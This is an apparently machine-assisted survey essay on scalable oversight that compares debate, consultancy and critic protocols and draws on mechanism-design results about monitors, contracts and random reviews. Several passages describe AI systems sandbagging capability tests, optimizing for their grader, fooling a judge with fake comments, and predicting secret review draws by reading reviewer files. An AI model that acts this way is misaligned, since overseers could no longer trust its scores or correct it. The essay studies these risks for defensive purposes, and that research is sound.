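Whether debate looks worthwhile depends heavily on what researchers compare it with. Suppose a model answers 75 out of 100 questions correctly, and a judge always accepts the answer the model argues for. If the model argues for its own answers, the judge gets 75 right. If researchers assign it the correct answer on half the questions and a wrong answer on the rest, the judge gets 50 right. A debate protocol that led to 70 right answers would score 20 points higher than the second setup and 5 points lower than the first.

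Khan's and Carro's teams both used the adviser that has to lie half the time. In open consultancy, the adviser chooses its own answer instead. Recchia and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no published test in which any oversight protocol had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model as the adviser. Carro's experiment isn't such a test, because its adviser had to defend assigned answers.

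The lying adviser is still worth testing, because oversight matters most when a model is trying to mislead people. Roger (2024) proposed a harder version of open consultancy, in which the adviser chooses its answer but has first been trained to convince judges. This tests whether a protocol improves on what developers would get by training a model to please its raters.

It also helps to report results separately for cases where the model is right and cases where it is wrong. Recchia's both-sides arguments appeared to give no benefit in the overall score, but they helped when the model was wrong. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* found a similar pattern with AI judges. Debate had no consistent overall advantage over open consultancy, but did better when the overseen model had chosen the wrong answer. If wrong answers are rare but very harmful, a method that helps catch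 them may be worth using even if it doesn't improve the overall score.

### One critic or a longer debate

The experiments that most directly compare elaborate protocols with simple ones use only AI models as judges. Elasky and colleagues used open consultancy as their baseline. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the debates, a critic first said whether it agreed with the solution, and then both sides argued.

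Elasky and colleagues tested debate with five pairs of models. Debate did better in three pairs, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, and made no difference in the other two. They found that the critic helped only if it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairs that didn't improve, the judges did much less checking of their own after reading the critic's view. With only five pairs, this explanation is still a hypothesis.

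They then removed the later rounds, so that the judge saw only the solution and one critique, and the verdicts were just as good. For these tasks, most of the value of debate came from a single independent objection, and the rebuttals only made the debate longer. This may not hold for human judges. Parrish's one-turn debates did not help them, while Khan's three-round debates did, although Khan also had better models and a way to verify quotations.

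*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, by Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), replaces adversarial debate with discussion. Two advisers start with different answers, look for the point on which their disagreement depends, and may change their minds. AI judges reached the right answer 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with debate. In the basic setup, one of the two initial answers is right, so 49.2% is about what random guessing would give.

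The discussion makes the judge's job easier largely because the judge normally accepts any answer the advisers agree on. Jiang and colleagues prove that accuracy then depends mainly on the advisers, but they assume that both advisers follow instructions and reason honestly. If the advisers agreed on a falsehood, the judge would have no objection to consider, so the result gives little support for using discussion to oversee models that might deceive.

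Adding judges did not help much either. *SLMJury* (2026) compared small language models as judges of whether an answer was correct. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time and the best panel of three 89.61%, at three times the cost. When the judges debated, they never did better than the strongest of them alone.

These results favour simple protocols, but they also favour having a critic over having none. They don't show whether people would find the simple protocols easier to follow, since none of the judges was human.

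### A test of whether judges understand the protocol

None of these experiments with people measured how well the judges understood the protocol and compared that with their verdicts. Recchia and colleagues asked comprehension questions in their first study, but only to exclude people who got more than three wrong. Carro and colleagues checked attention with a question about the subject of the debate. Liu and colleagues let people continue only if they knew that their task was to choose the side accusing the real culprit. Everyone in the results had passed this check, so it can't show whether understanding matters.

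Liu and colleagues came closest when they analysed 242 written explanations for signs of what judges thought they were doing. In 155, the judge was trying to find the culprit. In 46, the judge looked for clues that were not in the story, and in 13 the judge considered only how well each side had argued. The remaining 28 mixed the search for the culprit with an assessment of the arguments. These differences had no clear connection with accuracy. The categories were also hard to apply. Two researchers working separately agreed on only 70% of the explanations. Even a judge who understood the task might not know why a debate should help with it.

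A direct test could use short invented debates in which a judge who has missed something will give a different answer from one who hasn't. Some cases that Irving and colleagues describe would work with little change.

| What the judge has to understand | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| The argument | Both debaters accept three statements. Does the disputed fourth one follow? | Yes, in the case of the functors |
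| The rules | Bob makes a moving point and a minor one. Alice shows only that the minor one is misleading. Who should win? | Alice |
| The reason for the rules | Bob leaves Alice's claim about a pixel unchallenged, but he has already used the one pixel he may reveal. Has he admitted that she is right? | No |

The question about the pixel is useful because people will get it wrong if they have only memorised that silence counts as an admission, without understanding that Bob's silence is informative only when he could have exposed a lie.

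The same people would then judge full debates with known answers. Researchers would have to assign explanations of the rules at random, because clever or careful people might both understand the rules better and give better verdicts, even if understanding the rules didn't help. One group would get the bare rules, and another would get the rules with the reasons for them. A third would get the bare rules and an unrelated text as long as the reasons, in case the extra reading makes people more careful or more tired. Repeating the experiment with a single critique instead of a debate would show whether the simpler protocol is easier to understand and whether that improves the verdicts.

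It is unclear whether judges do better when they understand why a mechanism works. In the school-matching experiment by Gonczarowski and colleagues, people who learned why honesty was best did not behave very differently. If judges are similar, developers could concentrate on giving them questions they can answer, and leave it to auditors to understand why the mechanism works. Testing this would take more people than most of these studies had. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in accuracy from 58% to 68%, researchers would need about 360 judges in each group if each judged one debate, whereas Carro's debate group had 92.

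## When a more complex protocol does better

Participants in an obviously strategy-proof (OSP) mechanism don't have to reason about what the others might do. Few outcome rules can be implemented with OSP mechanisms, and a designer who insists on using one has to give up some good outcomes. Recent models of AI oversight contain a similar trade-off, in which elaborate protocols can do better than simple ones while their assumptions hold, but much worse when those assumptions fail.

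### What simplicity rules out

School districts often want a stable match, in which no student and school would both prefer each other to what they got. *Stable Matching Mechanisms are Not Obviously Strategy-Proof* (2015) proves that, in general, no mechanism that always produces a stable match is OSP for either the students or the schools.

A small example shows the difficulty. Three schools have one place each and rank three students as follows:

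| School | First priority | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | Dina | Emil | Farah |
| North | Emil | Farah | Dina |
| South | Farah | Dina | Emil |

Dina likes North best, then South, then East. Under deferred acceptance, an honest list may get her only East. This happens if Emil lists South and then North while Farah lists North and then South, because the three students displace one another until only East is left for Dina. If she falsely lists South first, she may get it if Emil wants East and Farah wants North. The worst result of honesty is worse than the best result of lying, so honesty fails the OSP test even though it is her dominant strategy.

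The problem disappears if the schools' priorities are similar enough. If all three schools ranked the students in the same order, the students could choose schools in that order, which is OSP and gives a stable match. If the priorities differ too much, a district that insists on OSP has to override some of them, such as those for siblings or neighbours.

In auctions of several items, the loss can be much larger. Suppose ten bidders each want a different one of ten paintings and value it at $100. Giving each bidder the right painting creates $1,000 of value. A clock auction that sells all ten as one bundle is OSP, but it creates only $100 because a single bidder takes everything. Ron proves in *Impossibilities for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2023) that no OSP auction can guarantee a larger share of the possible value than this one, here a tenth. The theorem covers auctions that use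 no randomness, never pay bidders and never leave an honest bidder with a loss. An extension of Vickrey's auction, in which honesty is a dominant strategy, achieves the full $1,000.

A designer can't get an OSP mechanism by holding ten clock auctions in a row, even though each is OSP on its own. Consider a bidder who values one painting at $3.50 and the next at $10. When the price of the first reaches $4, she should leave. If she does, the worst that can happen is that she loses the second painting too and gains nothing. If she stays in by mistake, the best that can happen is that someone outbids her and she later gets the second painting for free, gaining $10. Under Li's test, the series fails because the second outcome is better than the first, even though the $10 comes from good luck in an unrelated auction. Two clock auctions in a row seem unlikely to confuse many people who can manage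 one, so some of what a designer loses by insisting on OSP is due to the strictness of the test.

### Earning more from confused traders

A designer who gives up simplicity can no longer predict what confused participants will do. Li and Dworczak (2024), in *Are Simple Mechanisms Optimal when Agents are Unsophisticated?*, show that she may still come out ahead whatever they do. (This is Jiangtao Li, who also worked with Börgers.)

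Their main example is a trading platform, with all prices tripled here. Anton values an asset at $0 or $2, and Bea values it at $1 or $3. Either can buy or sell one unit, and the platform charges the buyer a $1 fee. In the most profitable OSP mechanism, the platform asks Anton whether he will sell for $0. If he refuses, it asks Bea whether she will sell for $1. If she also refuses, there is no trade. This happens only when the values are $2 and $3, which is 40% of the time, so the platform makes 60 cents on average.

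Now suppose that after both refusals the platform offers Anton a last chance to sell for $2. If he values the asset at $2, he accepts, so trade takes place in that case too. But if he values it at $0, he no longer knows what to do at the start. Selling at once gains him nothing. Refusing might let him sell for $2 later, or it might leave him paying $2 (Bea's price plus the fee) for something worthless to him. The platform doesn't need to know which he will choose, because it earns $1 in every case. If he refuses, either Bea sells to him or he gets the last offer and accepts it.

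The confusion hurts Anton, so a designer who cared about the traders might still prefer the OSP version. The result also varies with the setting. For an auction of a single object, Li and Dworczak show that no complex auction is sure to beat the best simple one on average, whatever confused bidders do. A seller can still improve slightly on a clock auction by letting bidders jump ahead of the current price. Her revenue stays the same if nobody jumps and rises if somebody does.

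For oversight, this means an AI system doesn't have to recognise its best strategy if everything else it might plausibly do leads to an acceptable verdict. But the designer has to check all those possibilities, which is harder for a debater who can write anything within the word limit than for Anton, who has only two yes-or-no decisions.

### Paying a share of the output

In *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, Carroll (2015) gives one of the best arguments for simplicity when the designer doesn't know what the other side can do. An employer knows some of a worker's options but suspects there are others. She sees what he produces but not how, and she can't pay him less than nothing. She judges each contract by the worst average result it could give her. Carroll proves that no other fixed contract guarantees her more than the best linear one, which pays the worker a constant share of output.

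Suppose the employer knows that the worker can produce $1,500 of output at a cost of $100. If she pays him a third of output, he can earn $500, or $400 after his cost. He will choose a different action only if it leaves him at least as well off, so his pay will average at least $400. The employer keeps twice as much as she pays, so she is guaranteed at least $800. The best share under Carroll's formula is about 26%, which guarantees her about $825.

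A bonus with a threshold is easier to exploit. Suppose she pays $500 for any output worth at least $1,000, and the worker knows a way to produce exactly $1,000 without effort slightly more than four times in five, and nothing the rest of the time. He would prefer that to working, and she would keep only about $400 on average.

The argument assumes that the worker can't do much damage. Carroll sets the worst possible output at zero, so the worker may produce nothing but can't cause a loss. If he could also cause $1 million of damage, the best contract would still be linear, but it would pay him a share of the difference between his output and a $1 million loss. By the writer's calculation from Carroll's formulas, the employer would have to pay about $10,000 for $1,500 of work, and she could guarantee no better than a loss of about $18,400. In this example, she would do better to hire nobody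 whenever the possible damage exceeds $4,900.

Carroll also warns that the model doesn't suit cases where the worker might gain a great deal from bad actions, such as stealing all the output. An AI system with aims of its own could be such a worker. The UK AI Security Institute doesn't want to rule out sabotage when considering what an AI system might do, and it lists as an open problem which mechanism would be best if reducing the chance of harm also made the system less useful. Carroll's theorem is therefore a good reason to prefer simple rewards where the main danger is wasted or misdirected effort, but it has little bearing on sabotage.

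### How much power to give a weak monitor

Bergemann and colleagues compare simpler and more complex oversight in a single model. A strong AI system, the actor, has to choose a number, such as a dose or a budget. The right number is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the actor can identify it. The human's loss is the square of the actor's error. The actor may be biased, and with a bias of 0.3 it prefers a number 0.3 above the right one.

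A weaker AI system, the monitor, can't work out the right number but can detect the actor's bias, perhaps by reading its reasoning. The monitor may have a bias too. The human decides in advance which of three powers it gets:

- Under yes/no approval, the monitor either lets the actor choose freely or imposes the number 0.5.
- With permission sets, it decides which numbers the actor may choose.
- With reward design, it decides how much reward the actor gets for each number.

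Suppose the monitor has a bias of 0.1, and the actor has a bias of 0.3 with probability p and no bias otherwise. The table gives the human's average loss, which the writer calculated from the published formulas.

| Monitor's power | Actor is unbiased | Actor has a bias of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no approval | 0 | 0.090 |
| Permission sets | 0.003 | 0.063 |
| Reward design | 0.010 | 0.010 |

With yes/no approval, the monitor in this example always approves, because even the biased actor comes within 0.2 of the number the monitor would like, and imposing 0.5 would be worse for the monitor on average. With permission sets, the monitor stops the biased actor from going above 0.9. It also stops an unbiased actor from going below 0.2, because the monitor would like higher numbers. Reward design lets the monitor steer either kind of actor to exactly 0.1 above the right number.

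Approval is best for the human if p is below 1/11, or about 9%. Permission sets are best from there up to 11/91, or about 12%, and reward design is best above that. Approval does well at low p only because the monitor never intervenes, so its bias does no harm.

A designer who had no idea what p was would have good reason to choose reward design. If the actor turned out never to be biased, she would do 0.01 worse than with approval. If she chose approval and the actor turned out always to be biased, she would do 0.08 worse than with reward design.

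The best protocol also depends on the monitor's bias. If p stays at 5%, reward design is best while the bias is below about 0.06, permission sets are best from there up to about 0.08, and approval is best beyond that. More elaborate powers are useful when the monitor is good, but they also let a bad monitor do more damage.

### A perfect protocol and a small mistake

Bergemann and colleagues then design a protocol that beats all three. The monitor reports the actor's bias, and the protocol applies a reward schedule that cancels a bias of that size. If the report is accurate, the actor chooses the right number.

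On its own, this would tempt a monitor with a bias of 0.1 to report a figure 0.1 too low, since the actor would then choose the number the monitor wanted. To prevent this, every schedule also offers rewards for two absurd choices, for example 1.8 and −0.8. After an accurate report, the actor never gains by taking either. But the actor sometimes takes 1.8 if the monitor has understated the bias, and −0.8 if the monitor has overstated it. Both are so far from what the monitor wants that it does best to report accurately, and the human's loss is then zero. The designer only needs to know that the monitor's bias lies within certain limits, about 0.18 in either direction for these two numbers.

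The proof assumes that the monitor measures the actor's bias exactly. The writer calculated the following figures for a case where it doesn't. If the monitor reports a bias 0.1 too low, the actor chooses a number 0.1 too high when the right number is below 0.9, and chooses 1.8 when the right number is above 0.9. The otherwise perfect protocol then has an average loss of about 0.081, almost as much as the 0.083 from ignoring both AI systems and always choosing 0.5. Under plain reward design, the same mistake would leave the actor's choice 0.2 too high, for a loss of 0.04.

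If the monitor reports a bias 0.1 too high, the perfect protocol again loses 0.081, while plain reward design loses nothing because the mistake happens to cancel the monitor's own bias.

Suppose some reports are off by 0.1, equally often in each direction, and the rest are accurate. The perfect protocol then does better than plain reward design as long as fewer than about one report in seven is wrong. But it does worse if every report is off by just 0.02, losing about 0.014 on average, compared with 0.010 for plain reward design.

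Shortening the menu doesn't make the protocol safer. If the menu had schedules only for biases of 0 and 0.3, the monitor couldn't make a small mistake, but mistaking one bias for the other would cause a loss of about 0.34. Less extreme temptations reduce the loss somewhat. With 1.56 and −0.56 as the absurd choices, a mistake of 0.1 causes a loss of about 0.046 instead of 0.081. But the protocol then keeps the monitor honest only if its bias is no more than about 0.1.

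The protocol also fails Li's test for the monitor. A monitor with a bias of 0.1 that understates the actor's bias by 0.1 gets exactly its preferred number nine times in ten and a very bad result the tenth time. Honest reporting is better on average, but a monitor that learned by trial and error would see the lie succeed repeatedly before it saw the bad result.

### When evaluation adds nothing

In another model by Bergemann and colleagues, the simplest option can be the best even if everyone reasons perfectly. A developer first tests how capable an AI system is, then caps the numbers the system may choose. The system can hide its ability by underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging, but it can't fake ability it lacks.

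Suppose a system's capability is the highest number it can choose, and lies somewhere between 0.5 and 1. Suppose too that bias rises with capability, from 0.1 for the least capable system to 0.3 for the most capable. If the developer could see capability directly, she would cap the most capable system at 0.7 and let a system with a capability of 0.75 go as high as it could. But if she based the cap on test scores, the most capable system would deliberately score 0.75 to get the looser cap.

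Bergemann and colleagues prove that in this situation no set of caps the developer could base on test scores does better than one cap for everyone. If every capability in the range is equally likely, the best common cap is about 0.75, by the writer's calculation.

The result changes if more capable systems are less biased. The developer then wants to give higher scorers more freedom, so no system gains by underperforming, and caps based on scores work as well as they would if she knew each system's true capability. A complex protocol is therefore worth having only if the AI system has no reason to distort the information the protocol depends on.

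The safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all require stronger safeguards for more capable models, which rewards sandbagging. Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which models underperformed after reading that a high score would lead to restrictions. They also mention techniques meant to reveal hidden ability, such as adding a little noise to the model. If these worked reliably, scores would again be useful to the developer.

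### Two agents with opposite biases

Bergemann and colleagues also show how to use two AI agents to correct each other. In the simplest case, both agents know the right number, and the designer knows only that their biases are equal and opposite. Suppose one agent prefers a number 0.3 too high and the other a number 0.3 too low. The designer subtracts from each agent's reward 4.5 times the square of the difference between their choices. The agents then choose numbers closer together, one 0.03 above the right number and the other 0.03 below it. A larger penalty brings both choices as close to the right number as the designer likes.

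If the two agents have the same bias, the rule does nothing to correct it. When both choose 0.3 too much, they agree perfectly, so the rule penalizes neither and the designer has no sign that anything is wrong. This matters for protocols that set two copies of one model against each other, since the copies may well share their biases.

A penalty for disagreement is easy to understand, but this protocol is still risky because it depends on an assumption about how the agents' errors are related. The penalty can't test that assumption, so an auditor would need separate evidence, such as the agents' results on questions with known answers.

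### Rules that are easy to game

Simple rules have another weakness when they are public, because people and AI systems can optimize for the rule instead of its purpose. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) gives the example of the *U.S. News* law school rankings, which used a published formula with fixed weights, including 25% for selectivity. Some schools cut their full-time enrolment to raise the median test scores of those who remained. Others created jobs for their own graduates to improve their employment figures.

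AI systems may also try to satisfy the scoring rule itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a way to measure whether a model pursues whatever it believes its grader rewards, by changing the model's beliefs about the grader and looking for changes in its behaviour. A model that adopts a coding style after learning that its grader likes it may think that users like it too, so the test has to use cases where the grader and other people want different things. A model that does pursue its grader's rewards can learn what to aim for from a clear public scoring rule.

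Ederer and colleagues study an employer who wants a worker to divide his effort between two tasks. Only the worker knows which task he finds easier. If the employer announces fixed rates of pay for each task, no rates will get both kinds of worker to do some of each. Offering a choice of pay schemes doesn't help either. A more complicated formula might help, but it would be hard to design and hard for the worker to understand.

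Their solution is to keep the pay formula simple and hide part of it. Suppose a worker has ten hours to divide between two tasks. The employer tells him that a coin toss will decide which task pays $30 an hour and which pays $10, and that he will learn the result only when the work is done. He earns either $300 or $100 if he spends all ten hours on one task, and $200 for certain if he spends five on each. Both choices pay $200 on average, so a worker who dislikes risk and only slightly prefers one task will divide his time evenly.

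The employer has to pay a worker who dislikes risk extra to accept the uncertainty. Ederer and colleagues show that a fully public scheme is better if the employer already knows which task the worker prefers, if the worker doesn't dislike risk enough to balance his effort between the tasks, or if the employer doesn't gain enough from that balance. Secrecy works best when the worker only slightly prefers one task and strongly dislikes risk.

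### Public rules and secret draws

An AI system trained to maximise its average reward may not dislike risk. In that case, hiding the coin toss achieves nothing in the example with two tasks. The system would treat each task's secret rate as $20 an hour and spend all ten hours on whichever task it found easier.

Random choice can still help with participants who don't mind risk, even without secrecy. Carroll's theorem covers only fixed contracts, and *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem* (Kambhampati, 2022) proves that the employer can get a better guarantee by choosing at random between two linear contracts. In the earlier example, paying 26% of output guarantees her about $825. If she tosses a coin to choose between paying 26% and 16%, her guarantee rises to about $881, by the writer's calculation.

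The gain arises because the employer doesn't know all of the worker's options. At 26%, her worst case is that the worker has a free way to produce about $1,115. If the toss gives him 16%, he still prefers that option to his others, so she gets the same output and pays less. *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues, 2025) finds that the gain from the best random choice can be arbitrarily large in some cases. Every contract the worker might see is still linear, so none is harder for him to understand.

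In this scheme the worker learns the result of the toss before he starts. If the employer kept the result secret, a worker who didn't mind risk would act as if his share were 21%, and the employer's guarantee would fall to about $809. The gain also requires the toss to come after the worker's options are fixed.

Secrecy is more useful when it saves reviewers work. Suppose an AI system writes ten pieces of software and a reviewer has time to examine only one. If the system knows which one, it can neglect the other nine. If the reviewer chooses at random and keeps the choice secret, each piece has a one in ten chance of being reviewed. A system that maximises its average reward then treats all ten alike, as it would if the reviewer examined every piece and gave each a tenth of the weight. The random checks in Jiawei Li and colleagues' debate protocol save work in a similar way.

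A rule of this kind can be both simple and hard to game. Everyone can know that the reviewer examines one piece in ten, chosen at random, and that the system loses its reward if the reviewer finds a serious flaw. The choice of pieces stays secret until the work is finished. The reviewer could also seal the random numbers in advance and open them after the review, so that an auditor could confirm that the choice was random and that nobody changed it to favour or punish the system.

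The secret draw works only if the AI system can't predict it, which may be hard to ensure if the system can read the reviewer's files or influence the software that makes the draw. The draw also protects only against selective effort. It doesn't help if the system has learned a trick that fools the reviewer on every piece, as one of the models trained by Kenton and colleagues did with its fake comments from the judge.
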